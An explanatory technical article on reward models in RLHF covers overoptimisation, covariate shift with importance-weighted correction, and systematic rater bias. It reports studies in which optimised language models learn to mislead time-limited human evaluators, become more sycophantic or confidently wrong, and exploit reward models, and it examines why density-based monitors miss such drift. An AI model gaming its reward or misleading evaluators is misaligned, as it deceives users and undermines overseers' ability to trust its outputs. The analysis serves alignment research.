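# Covariate shift and systematic label error in monitoring reward models

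## How reward models are trained, used and monitored

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on the judgments of human raters and then use it to improve a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use the reward model's scores because raters cannot read every response produced during training.

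Reward models are also used to choose among candidate answers and to filter machine-written training data (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program that checks the answer instead of a reward model. Such a program needs an answer key or a precise specification, and much of what people ask of a language model, such as advice, summaries and explanations, has neither. The score for these answers depends on what raters preferred.

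A reward model's score can mislead for two different reasons. The language model may drift towards responses unlike any the raters saw, for which the reward model has little relevant training data. This is covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur while the correct label for each stays the same. Alternatively, the raters may have made consistent errors, and the reward model may have learned to reproduce them. This is systematic label error. A common proposal for monitoring reward models is to watch for unfamiliar inputs. This is obviously relevant to covariate shift, but it is much less clear whether it can help with label error.

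### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers take a language model already trained on example answers, sample two responses to the same prompt, and ask a rater which is better. Comparing two answers is easier than grading one. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still know which of two answers is safer or more accurate. Zhao adds that the choice of pairs limits what the reward model can learn. If every losing response is plainly bad, the model may learn about format and refusals but very little about subtle untruths.

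To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

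The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training looks for scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model. If $\hat r$ puts the winner two points ahead, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss; if it puts the winner two points behind, the pair adds about 2.13. The training algorithm adjusts the network to bring the average down.

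This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 5 therefore means nothing on its own, and a monitor cannot treat a high raw score as a sign of high quality.

More important for what follows, the loss contains the raters' choices and no other evidence about quality. So it is worth keeping three scores apart:

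- The **target reward**, $r^*$, is the quality that the labels were meant to record, such as whether an answer is correct and useful.
- The **rater reward**, $\tilde r$, is the score that would exactly reproduce the raters' actual choices, on labelled and unlabelled responses alike.
- The **reward model**, $\hat r$, is the network that developers actually have. It estimates $\tilde r$ from a finite number of comparisons.

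Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw much the same distinction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They separate an "oracle" reward for correctness, the ratings that people give in limited time, and the cheaper automatic reward that imitates those ratings in training.

Developers normally check a reward model by holding back some preference pairs and counting how often $\hat r$ ranks the two responses as the rater did. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on a summarization task. Average accuracy on held-back pairs ranged from 65.8% for the smallest size to 71.4% for the largest, and models of the same size differed very little. This accuracy measures agreement between $\hat r$ and the raters, so it would be just as high if the raters were consistently wrong.

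### Optimizing a policy against the score

The language model that developers optimize is called the policy, and the same model before optimization is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high average score without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

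The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference policy, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the term penalizes divergence.

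For a fixed reward model, the exact solution to this problem is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. Optimization therefore reweights the reference policy's responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, if one response scores one point more than another, its odds against the other are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they were under the reference policy. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution. Ackermann and colleagues explain the penalty as a way of keeping the policy near the responses on which the reward model was trained. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty can limit the exploitation of errors in $\hat r$ but does not correct them.

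Best-of-$n$ is simpler and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, the system draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. A formula derived in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) implies that with $n = 16$, a response at the 90th percentile of reward becomes about 3.3 times as likely as before, while a response at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Yet the KL divergence stays modest, at about 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ and about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ by the usual formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$ (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms).

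### Rising scores, falling quality

When either method is pushed hard enough, the reward model's score keeps rising while independently judged quality stalls or falls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, describes an early example from Atari video games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new game-playing agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose, but its actual game score collapsed.

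Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization increased, gold scores first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and peaked at $d = a/2b$. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this finding may depend on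 the training settings.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria. In a medical test, the independent score peaked at 31.2% near training step 240 and then declined, while the training-side score kept rising to 72%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of labeled comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grows slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow should grow only with the logarithm of $M$.

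The gold-model experiments are an imperfect guide to human feedback because the gold model both supplies the labels and grades the outcome. This makes $\tilde r$ and $r^*$ identical by construction, so the labels cannot be biased, and any error must be a difference between $\hat r$ and $\tilde r$.

Wen and colleagues ran RLHF in three settings, two involving questions about long passages and one involving programming, and asked people to judge the outputs under time limits of three to ten minutes. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. A team that relied on those evaluators alone would have concluded that the training had worked, so a check on quality has to be independent of the raters' mistakes as well as of the reward model.

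### The monitoring proposal

The rise-then-fall pattern is one reason to want an alarm. Another is that reward models tend to become less accurate on unfamiliar material. Liu and colleagues report lower accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. The proposal is to validate the reward model on some region of inputs, let optimization proceed while the policy's responses stay inside that region, and raise an alarm when they leave it. The alarm might halt training or call in a human. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggested something close to this in 2018, which was to detect out-of-distribution inputs and treat them as a cue to defer to a human operator.

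A density alarm is a monitor that fires when inputs are improbable under a chosen reference distribution, or far from it. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted one from image and text classification to reward models, and found that unfamiliar responses reduce reward models' performance more than unfamiliar prompts do. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, offer a more developed version. Their method records the reward model's internal representations of responses from the policy before reinforcement learning, then measures how far each new response's representation lies from them, taking the shape of their distribution into account. It flags a response if a distance that large would occur less than, say, 1% of the time. The share of flagged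 responses provides a running measure of reward exploitation and a signal to stop training. They report that responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets.

Many developers already use a cruder version of this idea. Aouad and colleagues describe keeping the policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy as the "consensus recipe" against over-optimization. But KL divergence is a rough measure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable improvement, and they note that a small, well-targeted change to a policy could greatly alter its behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

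All of these monitors rely on the assumption that a high $\hat r$ indicates a high $r^*$ inside the validated region. Validation on held-out labels shows only that $\hat r$ is close to $\tilde r$ in that region.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose that on hard factual questions the reference policy gives a confident wrong answer 40% of the time and a hedged correct answer 60% of the time. Hurried raters choose the confident wrong answer in 73% of comparisons, which makes it one point better under $\tilde r$, although it is worse under $r^*$. The labelled data contain many such pairs, so the reward model learns the one-point lead almost perfectly and passes validation. Optimizing with $\beta = 0.5$ then multiplies the odds of a confident wrong answer by 7.4 and raises its share of responses from 40% to 83%. (Best-of-4 would raise it to 87%.) The KL divergence of the reinforcement-learned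 policy from the reference policy is about 0.4 nats, slightly less than the usual formula gives for best-of-3. Raters saw both kinds of answer constantly, so an alarm that checks responses one at a time would detect nothing unusual. A monitor that compares whole samples might detect the change in the mix of answers.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, although the researchers could not tell which influenced the other. Reward models show a similar bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to identical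 responses, and the reward models consistently favoured higher confidence, whether or not raters had originally chosen the response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists length and agreement with the user among the other features that raise ratings even when raters are supposed to be judging something else.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that emphatic expressions of certainty in preference data were slightly more common in the responses that raters rejected. The raters disliked hedging. The example still holds as long as "confident" means only "unhedged", and a plain false statement is probably more worrying than an emphatic one anyway, because it looks so ordinary.

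The same arithmetic applies to behaviours other than confidence. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization makes a behaviour more common whenever it is overrepresented among the reference policy's high-scoring responses. They study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and trace its high scores to bias in the raters' choices. The behaviour can spread this way even if the policy produces only responses that the reference policy could also have given.

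## Covariate shift: new responses, unchanged correct preferences

Under covariate shift, the reward model can become unreliable even if raters judged every pair correctly. This happens when the policy writes responses that were rare or absent among those the raters judged. In the example of the confident wrong answers, by contrast, the optimized policy wrote only the kinds of responses that raters had already seen.

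The term comes from statistics, where a covariate is an input. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied problems such as sample surveys, in which the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, define covariate shift as a difference in $P(u)$ between training and use while $P(c \mid u)$ stays the same, where $u$ is an input and $c$ its label. For example, a survey that reaches too many pensioners fits this definition if those pensioners answer as other pensioners would.

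For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label records which response the rater chose. The labelled pairs came from the reference policy, but during optimization the reward model scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. This is covariate shift if raters would choose between the same two responses with the same probabilities whichever policy wrote them. This assumption is reasonable as long as the rater pool and the instructions stay the same. Raters who consistently make the same mistake also satisfy it.

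### When the shift does harm

A change in the inputs does not always harm a model. Shimodaira showed that the effect depends on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels. If it is, ordinary maximum likelihood, which weights every observation equally, is the best method in large samples even when the inputs shift. If it is not, the fitted model is a compromise that favours the inputs most common in the training data, so a different mix of inputs requires a different fit.

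An invented example shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose answers are short, medium or long, with lengths numbered 1, 2 and 3. Raters correctly score them 0, 2 and 0. The reward model can only multiply the length by a slope, so it can't represent this pattern. The reference policy writes 49% short answers, 49% medium and 2% long.

Given unlimited comparisons from this policy, the best-fitting slope is about 1.5. Nearly all the informative pairs contain a short answer and a medium one, and the medium one usually wins. Optimizing against this reward model with $\beta = 0.5$ produces a policy that writes 3% short answers, 54% medium and 43% long. Most informative pairs now contain a medium answer and a long one, and the medium one still usually wins. The best-fitting slope for the new policy's pairs is about −1.3, but the reward model still has a slope of 1.5.

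At this point the average true score has risen slightly, from 0.98 to 1.08. Halving $\beta$ raises the share of long answers to 94% and lowers the average true score to 0.12. The average score the reward model assigns rises at both steps, from 2.3 to 3.6 and then to 4.4. The true score can therefore rise and then fall even when every label is correct.

A reward model with a separate score for each length would avoid this problem if it had unlimited data. Sugiyama and colleagues report a similar criticism of the whole subject, that a complex enough model makes any correction unnecessary. They reply that very complex models have huge variance when data are limited. The criticism is partly valid for neural networks with billions of parameters, but the reply applies to them too. In the example, only about 4% of the reference policy's pairs compare a long answer with a shorter one, so a thousand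 labels would include about 40 of the comparisons that decide the outcome. Real responses also differ in far more ways than length.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues apply this analysis to RLHF. They assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that fit best on pairs from the reference policy, and $\theta^*$ those that fit best on pairs from the current policy. By definition, $\theta^*$ fits the current policy's pairs at least as well as $\theta^\circ$ does, and the two typically fit them equally well only before the first policy update. Collecting more labels on the reference policy's responses moves the estimate toward $\theta^\circ$ rather than $\theta^*$. Standard RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

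Developers could ask raters to compare responses from the current policy, but that takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead use importance weighting, which weights each old comparison by how often it would occur under the current policy relative to the old one.

The derivation is short. Under the reference policy, the probability of a particular record, consisting of a prompt, a winner and a loser, is

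$$P_{\text{ref}}(x,y_w,y_l) = P(x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\;P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x).$$

The factors are the probability of the prompt, the probabilities of the two responses, and the probability that the rater chooses $y_w$. For the current policy, replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\pi$ and call the result $P_\pi$. The quantity to minimize is the average loss over records from the current policy. Multiplying and dividing by $P_{\text{ref}}$ turns it into an average over the records that developers already have:

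$$\sum P_\pi \cdot \text{loss} \;=\; \sum P_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{P_\pi}{P_{\text{ref}}} \cdot \text{loss} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\,w \cdot \text{loss}\,\big].$$

The weight $w$ is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

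The term $P(x)$ cancels because the prompts have not changed. The preference term $P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ cancels because, under the covariate-shift assumption, raters would judge this pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. This second cancellation makes the method practical, because nobody knows the raters' true choice probabilities, but a language model can compute the remaining probabilities for any text.

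In the length example, comparisons between a medium and a long answer get a weight of about 24, while those between a short and a medium answer get about 0.06. Refitting with these weights recovers the slope of −1.3 without any new labels.

Under the optimized policy, $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ for each prompt, so the weight is greatest for pairs in which the reward model scores both responses highly. These pairs matter most during optimization, and they may be scarce in the data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) also connects this exponential reweighting to importance weighting under covariate shift.

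The method's main weakness is that the labelled data may contain too few of the responses the current policy produces. The derivation requires that the reference policy could have produced all of these responses. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every string of text some positive probability. But a response with probability $10^{-20}$ will not appear among a few hundred thousand labelled pairs, and reweighting those pairs cannot make up for the missing comparisons.

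The same problem appears in the paper's error bound, which limits how much worse the reweighted reward model can do, on the current policy's pairs, than the best reward model of its kind. One part of the bound grows with the flexibility of the reward model, and the other shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Both are multiplied by the largest possible weight. If that weight stays fixed, more data drives the excess loss towards zero, unlike in ordinary training. But the largest weight can be very large for long texts. If the current policy makes each token (a word or piece of a word) 5% more probable, the weight for two 100-token responses is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

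### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. In place of human raters, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs and later judged how often the trained policy's output beat a reference answer. In the corrected runs, the first round of training used an ordinary reward model. Each later round began by retraining the reward model on examples weighted for the current policy.

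| Task and language model | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected, two rounds | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

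The gains are large for summaries and modest for the chatbot. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgments instead, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from the weights. Raw weights vary so widely that the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 17,000 into about 1.01 and leaves the reweighted data almost the same as the original. They also tried powers up to 0.03. Every setting beat standard training, but results did not improve steadily as the weighting got stronger.

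After each round, the method also resets the KL penalty to measure divergence from the most recent policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further from the original. In a single run with the smallest Pythia model, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, with the old reward model still in place. The full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any reweighting, and the remaining four points are not much larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was about two to three points.

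A toy problem provides cleaner evidence. The responses were points in a plane, the reward model was a tiny network, and the researchers used the weights in full. As the policy moved, the ordinary reward model became inaccurate, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Reweighting restored accuracy near the current policy, and three rounds of training came close to the best possible result. So the mechanism is real, but it is uncertain how much it contributes to the improvement in language models.

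### Biased labels after reweighting

The preference term cancels out of the importance weight whether or not the raters were right. Weighting changes how much each comparison counts, but not which response the raters preferred.

For example, after optimization, a comparison between a confident wrong answer and a hedged correct one gets a weight of about 0.58, whichever answer the rater chose. The confident answer still wins 73% of the reweighted comparisons, so the retrained reward model again scores it one point higher.

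A larger reward model or more labels would not correct a bias in the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues analyse a reward model that has unlimited data and can match the raters' choice probabilities exactly. Covariate shift does no lasting harm under these conditions, but if the raters favour responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns the same bias.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that helps to separate the two problems. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap between a policy's average $\hat r$ and its average $r^*$ satisfies

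$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\,\big| \;\le\; C \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}.$$

The factor $C$ measures how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from those used to train the reward model. It equals 1 when neither has moved. When only the responses change, it is the root-mean-square of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference policy's responses. $C$ is about 3.1 in the length example but only about 1.3 in the example of the confident wrong answers.

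The square root measures the reward model's error against the target on its own training distribution. By the triangle inequality, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat r - \tilde r)^2\big]} + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\tilde r - r^*)^2\big]}.$$

More labels and a better network can shrink the first term but not the second, which is the raters' systematic error. Tang and colleagues note that the error against the target usually cannot be observed from preference labels. Keeping $C$ near 1 prevents that error from being magnified but does not remove it.

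### Experiments without rater bias

The gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues come close to isolating covariate shift because their design excludes rater bias. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained to imitate it had between 3 million and 3 billion. In each pair, the researchers always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They also tried drawing the winner at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but the results were noisier.

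This procedure also rules out random mistakes. The labels preserve the gold model's ranking of every pair but not the size of the gap, so a pair with nearly equal gold scores counts the same as one with very different scores.

Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that reproduced the gold ranking perfectly would always pick the candidate with the highest gold score. The average gold score then could not fall as $n$ increased. In the experiments it eventually fell, so the smaller reward models must have ranked some responses differently from the gold model.

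Random errors alone in the smaller models' scores do not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a score equal to the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. Half the apparent improvement is then noise, but quality still rises with more optimization. Since quality fell instead, they mainly blame failures on responses outside the training distribution. They suggest that a reward model might learn that longer answers are better from data in which this is true, then keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

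That attribution is inferred from the shape of the curves, but other results fit it. The decline was weaker for larger reward models, as one would expect if the smaller ones were too simple to represent the gold model. More training data also improved the gold scores.

Gao and colleagues call the absence of rater bias the main limitation of their study. They note that real labellers may choose responses that only appear to match what they want. Ackermann and colleagues tested their corrected reward models in the same way, always marking the response with the higher score as the winner, so their results cannot show what happens when raters are biased.

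Researchers still use this design, with the same limits. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories. The models trained to imitate it belong to the same family, and the paper acknowledges that part of the measured advantage could reflect similarity to the gold model rather than human preference. The gold model may well have learned the voters' biases, which the experiment would then count as quality.

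A thought experiment can separate covariate shift from label error in the same way. Suppose a judge is always right but too expensive to consult on every response. Developers train a reward model on a sample of the judge's verdicts and optimize a policy against it. The labels contain no errors, but the policy may still find unusual responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The natural remedy is to have the judge label the policy's new responses and then retrain the reward model.

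Gao and colleagues estimate how much such fresh labels could help. For reinforcement learning, their gold score follows the curve $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Dividing the optimization into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, raises the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$ if the constants are the same in every round and the rounds' distances add up to $d$. Four rounds would add about $1.4\,bd$. This estimate assumes that the new labels come from the gold model. Human raters with a consistent bias would apply the same bias to the new responses.

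Even if a judge labels every response correctly, retraining can correct a reward model's mistaken score only after the judge has examined the response that received it. If the policy can plan actions it has never tried, its first attempt may do serious damage before the judge can label it.

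## Systematic label error: learning the wrong preference accurately

Suppose instead that the judge can label plenty of examples but consistently prefers flattering answers to accurate ones. A reward model trained on these labels may predict the judge's preferences almost perfectly, even on new responses, and still wrongly reward flattery over accuracy.

This is systematic label error. The raters' choices repeatedly depart from the target, so $\tilde r$ differs from $r^*$, and some feature of the prompt or response predicts how. The feature may belong to the response alone, like length or a confident tone, or it may also involve the prompt. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters who favour agreement prefer whichever answer endorses the view in the prompt, even if they favour neither side of the debate. A dataset that covers both sides of an issue can therefore still teach a reward model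 that agreement is good. One possible cause is that the rater shares the user's misconception. This is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models.

Technical papers often use definitions that exclude this kind of error. For example, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) uses $r^*$ for the annotator's own underlying reward, written here as $\tilde r$, so whatever the annotator consistently prefers counts as correct.

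### Noise, disagreement and changing answers

Random label noise consists of mistakes unrelated to any feature of the input, such as clicking the wrong button. If several raters judge the same pair, a majority vote removes most of these mistakes.

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review research showing that people's beliefs and identities influence which comments they label as toxic, and that such disagreement can be useful information. If 60% of raters prefer a brief answer and the rest prefer a detailed one, $\tilde r$ scores the brief answer about 0.4 points higher. Whether this is an error depends on what the developers want to measure. If they want to know what their users prefer, the labels are sound when 60% of users would also choose the brief answer, but systematically wrong when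 only 30% would, even though every rater reported an honest preference.

Concept shift is a change in the correct label. An answer that names a country's president may be right when a rater judges it and wrong after the next election. The correct label can also change when a developer rewrites the guidelines that define a good answer. Fresh labels from the same raters correct for concept shift but would repeat a systematic error. The two can be hard to tell apart from the labels alone. If raters choose warmer answers in June than they did in January, either the correct labels or the raters may have changed.

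Real datasets probably contain a mixture of all these. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a program called Cleanlab on five public preference datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels in each as suspect. These figures are not error rates, because Cleanlab flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. It can therefore flag honest disagreement and miss a bias that most raters share. In the earlier example, raters chose the confident wrong answer in 73% of comparisons, so the improbable labels are the 27% that are correct.

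### Why more labels remove noise but not bias

Suppose one response is better than another and would win 70% of comparisons if raters made no mistakes. Now flip 20% of the labels at random. The better response keeps 80% of its wins and gains 20% of its losses, so it wins $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of the time. In general, if $p$ is the original win rate and $\varepsilon$ the flip rate, the new win rate $p'$ satisfies

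$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,(p - \tfrac12).$$

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the better response still wins more often than it loses, so it still gets the higher score. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49.

Developers who know the flip rate can correct for the flipped labels, since $(0.62 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loss function that makes this correction for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The correction fails at a flip rate of 50%, when the labels contain no information.

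Bias, by contrast, can make the worse of two responses win more often. Suppose a flattering response is slightly worse than its rival and would win 45% of comparisons on its merits. Its log-odds of winning (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are about −0.2. If flattery adds 0.5, the log-odds rise to about +0.3, and the response wins about 57% of comparisons.

No rate of random flipping could have produced this result, because flipping every label would only raise 45% to 55%. One-sided mistakes can produce it. If raters wrongly choose the flattering response in 23% of the comparisons it should lose, and make no other mistakes, it wins 57% of the time. Only 12% of all the labels are then wrong, compared with 20% in the example of random noise, so the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm they do. Correcting for random noise with an assumed flip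 rate of 20% would make the estimate worse, raising the flattering response's estimated win rate from 57% to 62%.

More data also makes the majority right more often in the noisy example and wrong more often in the flattery example. With noise, the majority favours the better response about 89% of the time with 25 comparisons and 99% with 101. With flattery, it favours the worse response about 77% of the time with 25 comparisons, 93% with 101, and almost always with 1,001.

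Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive a similar result for training. They consider labels from a language model, which are cheaper than human labels but may contain systematic errors. They measure the error in the gradient, the direction in which a training step adjusts the model. If training uses only $N$ of these cheap labels, their formula for the expected squared error reduces to

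$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

Here $B$ is the difference between the average gradient under the cheap labels and under the correct ones, and $\sigma_f^2$ measures how much the gradient varies between examples. More labels shrink the second term but don't change the first. The squared error in the flattering response's estimated win rate splits the same way. Bias and random variation contribute about equally with 16 comparisons, but bias accounts for 98% of the error with 1,000. Frankel and colleagues reduce $B$ with a small set of human labels that they treat as correct, so their remedy is unavailable when the humans are the source of the bias.

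Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much sooner. It halved with about 16% of labels wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. This fits the calculation above, in which noise narrows the gaps without reversing the order.

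Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the widest score gaps or those with the narrowest. Swapping the wide-gap pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the narrow-gap pairs nearly destroyed it. Flattery would also cause errors in narrow-gap pairs, because a bonus of 0.5 reverses the order only when the flattering response is less than half a point worse.

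### How a reward model absorbs the bias

Let $F(x,y)$ equal 1 if a response is flattering and 0 if it is not. If raters otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model, and flattery adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, their choices follow

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) + 0.5\,[F(x,y_1) - F(x,y_2)]\big).$$

This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with $\tilde r = r^* + 0.5F$. The biased choices fit it perfectly, so a goodness-of-fit test would not detect the bias. Random noise is easier to detect with such a test. If raters flip 20% of their choices at random, an excellent response beats a terrible one at most 80% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce that ceiling exactly.

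Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider bias that comes from the rater's own condition. They propose that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In their model, the preference behind each label depends on the rater's state, whereas labels are usually treated as noisy samples from one stable preference. The reward model therefore learns from the average over all the states in which people worked. The effects of these states largely average out if they are independent and centred on the stable preference, but if stress keeps pushing choices in the same direction, its effect remains.

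To put numbers on this, let $p_0$ be the probability that an unstressed rater prefers a given response, $f$ the share of labels that come from stressed raters, and $\delta$ the change in probability that stress causes. The average preference is then

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

In their illustration, 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and stress raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. This turns an even split into a 53% preference for the comforting response. A reward model that fits this probability exactly scores the comforting response $\log(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$ higher. The same shift of three percentage points has a larger effect when the preference is already strong. Moving from 90% to 93% adds 0.39 to the reward difference. Even the smaller advantage can matter if it recurs across many prompts, because optimization with $\beta = 0.5$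 would multiply the comforting response's odds by about 1.27.

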